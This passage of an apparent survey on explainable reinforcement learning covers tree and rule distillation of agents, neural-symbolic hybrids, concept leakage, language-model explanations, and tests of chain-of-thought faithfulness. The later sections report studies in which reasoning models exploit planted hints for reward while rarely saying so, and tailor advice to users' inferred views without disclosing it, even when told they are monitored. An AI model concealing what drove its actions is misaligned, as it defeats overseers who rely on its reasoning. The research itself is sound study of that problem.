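Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found the same flaw with a simpler method, INTERPRETER, in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. INTERPRETER copies a network into a decision tree that takes the list of objects as input, then prints the tree as a short Python program. Each test in the tree compares one feature, or the difference between two, with a threshold, so nobody has to specify distances in advance. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the original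 networks on six of eight Atari games.

One of the six tests in INTERPRETER's program for Pong used the height of the opponent's paddle. The researchers replaced that height with the ball's. Without retraining, the edited program played ordinary Pong as well as before and kept its score when the opponent froze. The researchers also compared VIPER's weighting of states with plain DAgger on the Atari version of Pong, and trees of the same size scored about the same with either method. This conflicts with Bastani and colleagues' report that VIPER's weighting allows smaller trees, though INTERPRETER's trees use a different kind of test.

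Another experiment shows that a readable copy can match every action and still give the wrong reasons. The researchers copied an expert's policy for fertilising maize, which they describe as applying set amounts 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing, into a readable program. The program matched the policy's actions 100% of the time, but some of its tests involve grain weight and biomass, which a schedule of dates doesn't need. An agronomist confirmed that the features made sense, which is evidence that the program is plausible, but not that it gives the expert's reasons.

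### What learned object detection costs

In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) built the first SCoBots with a learned object detector. The detector learns from unlabelled images. A method called ECLAIRE then extracts if-then rules from the network that chooses the actions. A vote among the rules determines the action, so a reader who finds one matching rule still has to check the others.

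The table shows average scores over five episodes, using the set-up in which the rules did best with learned detection:

| | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Network, perfect objects | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Rules, perfect objects | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Network, learned detection | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, learned detection | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Network trained on the screen image | 16.4 | 90.3 |

In Boxing, poor detection caused most of the drop in score, lowering the network's score by 28 points before anyone extracted rules. In Pong, extracting the rules lowered the score about as much as the detector did, or more.

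The Pong result also depends on a person removing irrelevant relations. Without that step, the network with learned detection still won with a score of 16.8, but its rules lost with −7.6, so they are a poor guide to how the network wins.

### BlendRL: two policies side by side

In a SCoBot, every decision passes through the detector and then the rules. BlendRL, which Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) introduced in *BlendRL*, runs a neural policy and a logical policy in parallel and averages their action probabilities:

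$$\pi(a \mid s) = \beta\,\pi_{\text{neural}}(a \mid x) + (1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{logic}}(a \mid z)$$

Here x is the screen image, z is the list of objects, and β is a weight between 0 and 1 that changes with the state.

The language model GPT-4o writes the logical rules from a description of the game, and training adjusts how much each rule counts. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders to rescue a young kangaroo, one rule is to go up when the player is on a ladder. A second set of rules determines β, shifting weight to the network when a monkey or a coconut is close and to the logical policy when nothing is around. Training also rewards the agent for keeping both policies in use.

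The scores below compare BlendRL with a network trained by PPO and with NUDGE, a purely logical agent that used the same rules:

| Game | Network | Rules alone | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 790 | 3,058 | 12,619 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 64 | 4,204 |
| Donkey Kong | 2,080 | 122 | 3,541 |

BlendRL clearly scores much higher than the rules alone. Its advantage over the network alone is less certain, at least on Kangaroo, where the network's 790 is the same weak score that appears in the SCoBots paper. BlendRL needs no conversion after training, so it has no conversion loss. Making β readable also doesn't seem to lower returns. When Shindo and colleagues set β with a network instead of rules, returns fell by about half on both games they tried.

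The rules are part of the policy, but they don't always determine the action. Suppose β is 0.4, so the logical policy has most of the weight:

| Action | Logical policy | Network | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Up | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The logical policy favours going right, but the agent will most often go left because the network's preference is much stronger. This could easily happen, since BlendRL's logical policy tends to have mild preferences. In the paper's worked example, rule scores of 0.27 for up and 0.72 for right become probabilities of only 39% and 61%.

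BlendRL explains its neural policy with importance maps, which have all the weaknesses of saliency maps. Shindo and colleagues examined explanations of the neural and logic policies in a few states. When the neural policy controlled the agent, the logical explanation could leave out the object that mattered most, such as a monkey next to the player. The importance map highlighted such objects but was noisy.

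### Neural DNF-MT: a network that becomes a program

Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) took a third approach in *Neural DNF-MT*. They trained a network whose units behave roughly like "and" and "or", then rounded its weights to turn it into a logic program. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, which writes a rule as a list of alternatives, each a set of conditions that must all hold.

Every input lies between −1 (false) and 1 (true), and each unit first computes

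$$\sum_i w_i x_i + \delta\left(\max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|\right).$$

The unit counts as true if the result is positive. It acts as an "and" with δ = 1 and as an "or" with δ = −1. Suppose two inputs each have a weight of 6. For an "and", the second term is 6 − 12 = −6. If both inputs are true, the total is 12 − 6 = 6, which counts as true. If only one is true, the inputs cancel out and the total is −6, which counts as false. For an "or", the second term is +6, so one true input is enough to make the total positive.

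After training, the conversion goes as follows:

1. Remove every connection that makes no real difference to the agent's behaviour.
2. Round the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6.
3. Remove any connections that have become unnecessary.
4. Write each unit as a logical rule.

If the task calls for random choices, the last layer keeps its original weights and the program gives a probability for each action.

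Baugh and colleagues prove that when all the weights are −6, 0 or 6, the rules give exactly the same answers as the network. Any loss therefore comes from the earlier steps, mainly the rounding. These are average returns before and after conversion:

| Task | Trained network | Converted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Short corridor, position visible | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Five-cell corridor, position hidden | −14.2 | −15.4 |
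| Blackjack | −0.068 | −0.099 |
| Taxi | 7.42 | 7.60 |
| Door Corridor | −8.0 | −8.0 |

In two of the ten Taxi evaluations, the converted policy sometimes drove around until time ran out, which the average doesn't show. In Blackjack, the trained network departed from a reference strategy in 20.0% of states and the converted policy in 27.9%. The two must therefore disagree in at least 7.9% of states. They may disagree in many more, because changes toward the reference strategy in some states can cancel out changes away from it in others.

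In Door Corridor, the agent has to open three doors in a row. It never learned the task in six of 32 training runs, and 25 of the other 26 converted successfully. The one failure came from rounding the weights. The unit for opening a door was an "or" of three conditions with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In one state, only the condition with the smallest weight was true, and the total was about −1.3, so the unit stayed off. Rounding changed all three weights to 6, which raised the total to 6 and switched the unit on. The agent's rules then selected two actions at once, turning right and opening a door.

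A successful conversion can let people adapt an agent by editing its rules. The researchers changed Door Corridor so that the agent had to operate the goal like a door instead of walking into it. They edited the rules by hand and put them back into the network, which then solved the new task without retraining.

The Door Corridor rules are still hard to read because a neural encoder first turns the agent's view into true-or-false features with names like a_3. A rule such as "open if a_3" is exact, but readers can't interpret it until someone works out what a_3 stands for. The unnamed features in ReShap's trees have the same problem. Baugh and colleagues use a program to search for a definition of each feature in terms of what the agent sees.

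### Scoring each part separately

When the readable part of a hybrid makes some decisions and the network makes the rest, a single fidelity score for the whole agent can be misleading. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) studies classifiers that split decisions in the same way, and defines a hybrid's transparency as the percentage of the data that the readable model handles. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) uses this measure to compare how much accuracy different hybrids give up for transparency.

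For an agent, the equivalent is the share of steps that the readable part decides. Call this share T. If the explanation of the readable part matches the agent in a share F_R of those steps, and a surrogate matches the network in a share F_N of the others, the overall agreement is

$$F = T F_R + (1 - T) F_N.$$

Suppose a hybrid's readable rules decide 70% of steps and explain those decisions exactly. The network decides the other 30%, and a surrogate agrees with it on 80% of those steps. The hybrid's overall fidelity is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94.

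Out of every 100 steps, the network decides 30, and all 6 of the explanation's errors are in those 30. A surrogate that was wrong in 6% of both the network's steps and the other steps would also score 94%, but it would make fewer than two errors in the network's 30. If the hybrid works like BlendRL, the network takes over when an enemy is close, so the explanation is least reliable when a mistake is most likely to be fatal.

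The overall score also depends heavily on how often the readable part is in charge:

| Steps decided by the readable part | Surrogate's agreement on the rest | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 94% |
| 40% | 80% | 88% |
| 95% | 50% | 97.5% |

The second row could be the same agent later in a game. In Seaquest, more enemies appear as the score rises, and BlendRL relies more on its network. Overall agreement would then drop from 94% to 88%, although neither explanation has become worse. The third row has the best overall score but the worst explanation of the network.

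It is therefore better to publish T, F_R and F_N separately. F_N also needs a correction for chance, such as kappa. Readers need to know which part controls the agent at each step. If another network selects that part, they can't tell when the exact rules apply.

BlendRL doesn't fit the formula directly because both policies contribute to every decision. One solution is to round β to 0 or 1, an option Shindo and colleagues mention, so that only one policy acts at a time. Another is to count how often the logical policy and the blend have the same most probable action.

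SCoBots need a different score because every decision depends on both the detector and the rules. We could apply the rules to the objects' true positions and compare the result with the action the agent took using the detected positions. Since the rules are the same both times, any mismatch comes from the detector. If the detector is wrong in 10% of steps but its error changes the action in only half of those steps, the agreement is 95%. A person watching the screen could use this score to judge how far to rely on the rules.

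### When a concept holds more than its name suggests

The main objection to hybrids is that a learned concept may encode information that its name doesn't indicate. Readers can then misunderstand a rule that uses the concept, even when the agent follows the rule exactly.

The evidence comes mostly from concept bottleneck models, the classifiers that gave SCoBots part of their name. These models first predict a set of named concepts, then use only those concepts to predict the answer. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a model that had to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "this is a 4" and "this is a 5". The images contained no 4s or 5s, so both concepts should have been useless, but the probabilities the model gave them still helped to predict the answer. Researchers call this *leakage*. *Towards learning to explain with concept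 bottleneck models* (2022) explains that the probabilities preserve some of the structure of the image. For instance, a 9 probably looks more like a 4 than a 1 does.

The same thing could happen in an elevator. Suppose a network is trained together with the policy and gives every state a "long wait" score:

| Situation | Share of states | "Long wait" score | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short wait | 50% | 0.1 | continue |
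| Long wait, another car near | 25% | 0.6 | continue |
| Long wait, no car near | 25% | 0.9 | stop |

The rule is "stop if the long-wait score is above 0.75". The agent always follows it, so action agreement is 100%. Rounding the score to yes or no always gives the right answer, so the concept also seems accurate. But the building manager will conclude that the car stops for anyone who has clearly waited a long time, when it passes them whenever another car is near.

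*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the extra information about the answer that the score provides once we know the yes-or-no concept:

$$I_{\text{leakage}} = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

H is entropy in bits, y is the answer, c is the yes-or-no concept and ĉ is the score. In the elevator example, knowing only whether the wait is long leaves the action completely uncertain in half of all states, so the average uncertainty is 0.5 bits. Knowing the score leaves no uncertainty, so the leakage is 0.5 bits. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage between concepts from leakage about the task. The elevator score has both kinds, since it reveals where the other car is and therefore what the agent will do.

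The severity of leakage depends on how the hybrid learns its concepts. Grandien and colleagues' detector learns from images before the policy exists, so training the policy can't push extra information into the objects' positions. Neural DNF-MT is more prone to leakage because its encoder can learn together with the policy, although making every feature true or false removes the decimals that carried the leaked information in the digit example. In the Pong case, the feature for the opponent's paddle position contained only that position, and the tree correctly showed that the agent used it, so this wasn't leakage.

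A concept can also mislead because its definition contains a mistake. In BlendRL, a language model writes the code that calculates how true each concept is. In the code printed in the paper, the value of "close by" rises as the distance between two objects increases. This may be an error only in the printed version, since the trained agents did switch to their neural networks when enemies came near. But someone who read only the rules would never notice it.

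The simplest remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before the policy uses it. In the elevator example, the agent could no longer tell 0.6 from 0.9, so its rule could not depend on information hidden in that difference. The agent would also lose information it needs, so its return would probably fall. Rounding may not remove all leakage, because several yes-or-no concepts can form a code together. *Promises and Pitfalls* concludes that leakage may be a problem whatever form the concepts take. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls rounding an ad hoc fix and discusses a more principled one, the information bottleneck, which trains each concept's internal representation to contain all the information about that concept and nothing else.

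If the model also performs much better without rounding than with it, the list of concepts may be missing something. The elevator needs a second concept, "another car is near", which would make the policy less likely to encode that information in the waiting score. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm based on a similar idea, which chooses concepts so that any two states with the same description have the same best action. "Long wait" alone fails this requirement if the best action also depends on the other car.

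The most direct check is to change the situation and see how the concept's score changes. If moving a second car next to the waiting passenger lowers the "long wait" score from 0.9 to 0.6, the score doesn't measure waiting time alone. Comparing the features that an explanation and an agent use, as well as their actions, also helps. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2025) did this in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation*, where they copied neural policies for Car Racing and three Atari games into linear formulas over concepts. They report that the formulas use the same features as the networks and capture their behaviour in critical states.

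## Explanations in words, by language models and by the agents themselves

An explanation in words is easy to read, but its fidelity is hard to score. A decision tree gives an action for every state, while the sentence from the elevator example, "The car stopped at floor six because the passenger there had waited longest," gives an action for only one. The sentence could mean that the car would have passed floor six if the wait had been shorter, or that the car always stops at the floor with the longest wait. The first claim could be true and the second false, so the fidelity score depends on which one researchers test.

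Language models make the problem worse because they have learned from many human accounts of sensible behaviour and can give a plausible reason for an action without any information about the agent. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) describes using a language model to condense many recorded episodes into a short account of an agent's strategy. Users strongly preferred these accounts to recorded demonstrations, but Admoni found that the more abstract and fluent an explanation becomes, the harder it is to tell whether it is faithful. To score text for fidelity, researchers first have to turn it into claims that the agent's behaviour could contradict.

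### Turning sentences into rules

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, generate text from an agent's records and then convert the text into rules that can play the game:

1. Record the agent for about 10,000 steps and sort each feature's values into levels, such as low, medium and high.
2. Let a user ask a question such as "When will you accelerate left?" A language model translates it into a database query, which retrieves the matching records.
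3. Group similar records, drop the rare ones, and keep the levels that the rest of each group have in common. These form a condition, such as "position is low and speed is high".
4. Insert the conditions into a fixed sentence template.
5. To score the text, turn each condition into a rule, weighted by how often the agent takes that action when the condition holds. The action with the most weight wins, and a state that fits no condition uses the nearest one.

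The language model only interprets the question. Terra and colleagues also tried three language models for writing the explanations, but these left out some of the data and made mistakes in presenting the rest.

On Mountain Car, the rules matched 87.9% of the agent's actions with two levels per feature and 91.6% with five. The study also reports recall, the share of the agent's uses of each action that the rules match, apparently averaged over the three actions. Recall rose much more, from 62.7% to 91.6%. The lower figure is about what the rules would score if they matched two of the actions 94% of the time and never matched the third. Like kappa, recall can show that an explanation misses a rare action.

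Terra and colleagues also explained an agent that tilts mobile-phone antennas in a simulated network. They compared their method with Hayes and Shah's earlier one, which also underlies the policy graphs for cart-pole:

| Source of the rules | Agreement with the agent | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Shah's method, two levels | 72.0% | 0.527 |
| New method, two levels | 70.4% | 0.544 |
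| New method, six levels | 80.2% | 0.505 |
| Original agent | – | 0.554 |

The two-level rules agreed least with the agent but earned the most reward of the three sets. They are therefore a better replacement for the agent than the six-level text, but a worse explanation of it.

These agreement scores are probably too high, because Terra and colleagues used the same records to write the explanations and to test them. The scores also apply only to a reader who follows the text as a computer would. The five-level text for Mountain Car has about 16 conditions, about two of which appear under more than one action. A person is unlikely to add up the weights or search for the nearest condition, so their predictions could be much worse.

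### Soundness and fidelity

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (2025), Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues tested language models that write the explanations themselves. The prompt contained the state, the agent's action, and a list of how much each feature influenced the action, computed from the network's gradients. The researchers gave each explanation a score from 0 to 2 for soundness and another for fidelity. Soundness measures whether the explanation gets the physics right and connects the action to the agent's goal. Fidelity, as they define it, measures whether the explanation names the most influential features.

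Suppose a lander tilting left fires its left engine, and the most influential features were its angle and speed of rotation. The explanation "to correct the tilt and the rotation" scores 2 for fidelity, and "to correct the tilt" scores 1. If the agent had responded only to its horizontal position, "to correct the tilt" would still be sound, because the left engine reduces a left tilt, but not faithful.

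The study compared three ways of producing explanations. The first was a single prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The second had the model criticise and revise its explanations over four rounds. The third fine-tuned the model on 500 examples per task, which another language model, o1-preview, had written and people had checked. These are the average fidelity scores for 15 states of LunarLander:

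| Language model | Single prompt | Repeated revision | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.87 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.02 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.18 | 1.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.81 |

Fine-tuning helped the smallest models most. Revision helped them less, probably because they were poor critics. Llama 8B's fidelity rose to 1.83 when DeepSeek R1 did the criticising and scoring for it. All of these models are now old, and o1-preview already had a perfect score, so the task is too easy to distinguish between newer models.

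Soundness and fidelity scores were nearly identical throughout. With a single prompt, for example, GPT-4o scored 1.05 for soundness and 1.02 for fidelity. This is partly because the scoring rules set fidelity to 0 whenever soundness is 0, which makes them unsuitable for faulty agents. If training went wrong and a lander learned to fly away from its landing pad, an explanation that correctly reported this would contradict the agent's goal, so it would score 0 for soundness and therefore 0 for fidelity. An invented but sensible reason would score higher for soundness.

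The fidelity score also doesn't test whether the list of influential features is correct. If the gradients point to the wrong feature, a language model that repeats the mistake still scores 2. The score therefore measures how well the text reports the gradient-based explanation, which has its own errors.

Belouadah and colleagues also had three language models score the LunarLander explanations. The models' majority vote matched the human score exactly for 76% of explanations on soundness and 72% on fidelity. Automatic scoring makes larger tests practical, but it still has both problems.

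### A path through a distilled tree

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* gives a language model the path through a surrogate tree that leads to the chosen action, and the model describes that path in plain words. A list of influential features would not show how the agent uses them, so the model's account of that would be a guess.

The main tests used a simulated rescue mission in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The researchers wrote the agents' rules by hand, so they knew the true reason for every action. One version of the agents cleared rubble and rescued victims as they found them, and another explored all the rooms first. In some states both versions would make the same move. An expert checked how often GPT-4 named the right strategy in these ambiguous states, using 20 examples for each figure:

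| Information given to GPT-4 | Agents that rescue at once | Agents that explore first |
|---|---|---|
| Path through the tree | 90% | 90% |
| Recorded states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| Nothing about past behaviour | 70% | 0% |

GPT-4 tended to assume that an agent on a rescue mission would rescue people, so without the path it was often right about the first version and always wrong about the second. If the study had tested only agents that rescue at once, GPT-4 would have seemed to understand them reasonably well without any evidence.

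The path covers only the current decision, so it gives little information about what happens after that decision achieves its goal. For agents about to complete a rescue or clear some rubble, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly in 40% of cases when given the path and 75% when given the recorded states and actions.

When a language model explains an agent by describing a decision tree that copies it, fidelity can be lost both in the copying and in the description. An accurate description of the tree can therefore still be wrong about the agent. If the tree chooses the same action as the agent in 90% of states, the text describes the tree's path correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, both steps succeed only 81% of the time.

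Giving GPT-4 the path reduced the number of false statements but did not eliminate them. Readers can't be relied on to catch the mistakes. When the study asked 29 people to mark false information or faulty logic in the explanations, their marks had no significant relationship to the actual errors.

### Checking each claim against the agent

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, have the language model check its explanation against the agent before the user sees it. Their method, Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), goes as follows:

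1. Collect evidence with explanation tools, such as Shapley values, and draft an answer.
2. Split the draft into separate claims, and mark those that rest on unreliable tools or on the language model's general knowledge.
3. For each marked claim, plan a test whose result could contradict it.
4. Run the agent on the altered state, and label the claim corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.
5. Rewrite the answer. Refuted claims are removed or corrected, and inconclusive ones are left out or given as uncertain.

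Suppose the draft includes the claim that an agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron. FAX can remove the iron from the scene and run the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the claim fails.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on Crafter, a game of exploring, gathering materials and making tools. They trained one agent to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. Since these agents can take the same action for different reasons, general knowledge of the game isn't enough to explain them. To score an explanation, a language model derived five predictions from it, each consisting of a change to the state and the action that the agent should then take. The researchers made each change, ran the agent and counted the correct predictions. These are averages over 41 questions:

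| Method | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, with a general instruction to review its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Fluency was nearly perfect for every method that used a language model, whether or not the explanation was faithful. Reviewing the draft without running the agent made almost no difference. When Kim and colleagues started from identical drafts, FAX scored 0.22 higher than the general review and did better on 34 of the 41 questions. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the tests.

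Each explanation leads to its own predictions, some harder than others, so a score of 0.46 doesn't mean that 46% of the statements were true. FAX also has an advantage because it checks claims by editing states, which is how the benchmark scores them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare FAX with a language model that could query the agent equally often without targeting particular claims. The checks also raise the average number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) used per answer from 14,900 to 38,700.

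A test can also reject a true claim. In the earlier example of the two warning lights, the claim that the agent stopped because of the first light would fail the test whenever the second light was also on.

Kim and colleagues also tried their method on classifiers for diabetes, credit risk and reoffending, where random guessing would score 0.5. A language model with no access to the classifiers scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for FAX. For instance, it could guess that more previous crimes would raise the predicted risk of reoffending. The researchers then retrained each classifier without its most important feature. FAX scored 0.71 on the new classifiers, while the language model's score fell to 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures). When a model behaves as people expect, a plausible explanation can therefore pass a fidelity test even if it was written without access to the model.

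### Agents that write out their reasoning

Some agents produce their own explanations. Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models to write out their reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before answering or acting. The reward usually depends on the result, so training doesn't directly reward the model for describing its decision accurately.

We can write the policy of such an agent as

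$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_r p(r \mid s)\, p(a \mid s, r),$$

where s is everything the model has been given and r is the reasoning it writes. The first factor is the probability that it writes r, and the second is the probability that it then takes action a. If the second factor is the same for every r, the reasoning is decoration, and the model would have acted in the same way whatever it wrote. If the second factor depends only on r, the state can affect the action only through the text. Real models can fall anywhere between these extremes.

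### The hint test

Researchers often test written reasoning by planting a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C."
3. If the model switches to C, assume that the hint influenced it.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The score is how often a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two leading reasoning models. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%. Rewarding correct results during training improved these scores only modestly, and the gains soon levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

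Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 498 questions. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did little to predict its score. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| Source of the hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |
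| An expert's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models were more likely to acknowledge breaking rules than giving in to social pressure. The first figure may be low partly because of noise. Young's sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and it changed the answer in 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%. If small changes in a prompt cause random switches at a similar rate, they could account for more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row. In those cases, the model would have no influence to acknowledge.

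DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model version and the criteria for acknowledgement may also have differed. The criteria alone can change scores substantially. Young's companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 answers and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The strictest classifier required the reasoning to rely on the hint, while another accepted any mention of it. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models with one classifier, at 68.3%, and first with another, at 98.9%.

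People who see only a model's final answer learn much less than those who also see its reasoning. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Agents get much of their information from tools, such as a program that retrieves emails, rather than from the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of information affects what models disclose in their reasoning. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and asked for advice. The information came either from the user's message or from a tool, and either stated the preference or required the model to infer it from material such as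 emails. The researchers checked whether the models mentioned in their reasoning that they had decided to tailor the answer.

All 15 models disclosed this decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

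The study also measured how often models tailored an answer to the user's preference without disclosing it. If a model follows the preference in half of its answers and discloses this in 60% of those, then 20% of all its answers are tailored without disclosure. This measure may overstate the problem, because an answer that took the user's side for other reasons also counts as following the preference. Gema and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only questions on which the model took no firm position when it had no information about the user.

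### When the reasoning leaves something out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. An explanation can omit the hint without being false, since any short text has to leave out most of what happens inside a large network. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that the hint test marked as unfaithful counted as faithful under other tests. Giving models more computation when they answer raised the rate at which they mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings.

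Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can influence the answer through the reasoning without being mentioned in it. For example, a hint that favours C may lead the model to write down the arguments for C and omit those for B, and the model then chooses C because of what it has written. In the formula for the policy, the hint has changed p(r | s), the choice of reasoning. The text causes the answer, so it can fairly be defended as a partial explanation. But it doesn't show why the model considered only one side, which makes it less reassuring to someone reading it to find out whether the model is biased.

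The hint test also covers only influences that researchers think to plant. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead looks for unfaithful reasoning by changing parts of ordinary prompts and checking whether the answer changes. It found cases in which the reasoning contained no false reason but omitted an important part of the decision, so nobody could have predicted the model's action from the reasoning.

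### Swapping the reasoning

Researchers can test whether the text affects the action by replacing the text. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid. They combined the description of one situation with reasoning the model had written in another, where it had chosen a different move, and then forced it to choose one of the four moves immediately.

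The model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that went with the borrowed reasoning, depending on how much of that reasoning was used. It gave 13% to 17% to the move it had originally chosen in the situation shown. The borrowed reasoning therefore strongly influenced the action but did not fully determine it.

A single sentence could also change the model's decision. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model and added a statement that its second choice was correct. The model always switched to the suggested move if the probability of its eventual move was still below 70%, and switched 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6% of cases.

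The researchers also made the model choose a move at many points in its own reasoning. In the typical decision, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the text. When the model announced a decision, its preference had almost always settled before the announcement, typically 523 tokens earlier. In three cases, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked a direction but still chose to move that way.

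*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found a more complete effect in agents that manage files. Each test had two versions, one with a file locked and one with it unlocked. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never moved the locked one. When the researchers gave it the reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs (38%), nearly as often as it had moved the unlocked one. In this task the model seems to have acted on the lock state described in the reasoning, and hardly at all on the actual one.

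Written reasoning is therefore closest to a hybrid such as a SCoBot, except that a SCoBot's rule always has the same effect, while the effect of a sentence depends on a network that nobody can read. It isn't a white-box model like a decision tree, whose tests fix its action, because the network also processes the original situation and can produce different actions from the same sentence. It isn't a post-hoc explanation either, because deleting or replacing the reasoning can change the action, whereas deleting a surrogate tree or a saliency map leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged.

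Training could make the action depend more on the text. *Why2Speak* (2026) does this for models that decide whether to intervene in a situation, using the reward

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,d).$$

Here d is 1 if the model's decision after its full reasoning differs from the one it would make if the reasoning were cut short, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision earns 1.3 if it depended on the rest of the reasoning and 1 if it did not. This discourages text that has no effect, but it does not reward the model for disclosing everything that influenced it. A model could earn the bonus by delaying its decision until the last sentence and still have no incentive to mention a hint.

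## Whether faithful explanations help people find goals and bugs

Researchers have begun to test directly whether explanations help people, such as developers, work out what goal an agent is actually pursuing or why it keeps failing. Fidelity scores don't measure this, so the results bear on whether fidelity should be the field's main aim.

### The argument over fidelity

The case for putting fidelity first is that a false explanation misleads readers however clear it is. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of tests for comparing explanation methods, adds that people tend to favour simple explanations, so relying too much on human judgement could reward persuasiveness. It therefore scores methods on fidelity and stability (whether similar states get similar explanations) without human judges.

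*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that implausible explanations are the really useful ones. This makes sense if the aim is to find faults. The Pong tree that largely ignored the ball was useful because nobody expected that behaviour. But a surprising explanation is useful only if it is true, and the same paper advises researchers not to claim faithfulness for explanations of neural networks until there is a reliable way to check it.

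Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that the field prefers to measure fidelity and performance and neglects the people who use explanations. They consider *actionability*, an explanation's ability to affect or change what people do, "just as crucial". An exact explanation may not answer any of its user's questions. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about acting on an AI system's recommendations. They catalogued 60 actions the participants wanted to take and 12 kinds of information those actions relied on. For example, a doctor might want to know whether the system had considered a drug's contraindications, and a faithful account of how it weighed the patient's age would not answer that.

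Actionability can't be the only aim, because a false but convincing explanation also changes what people do. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend testing explanations with tasks that have correct answers, such as predicting an agent's next action or identifying its goal.

*XALIGN* (2026), which studies how experts interpret explanations, takes a third position, that faithfulness and stability are necessary but do not guarantee that anyone can act on an explanation.

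### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
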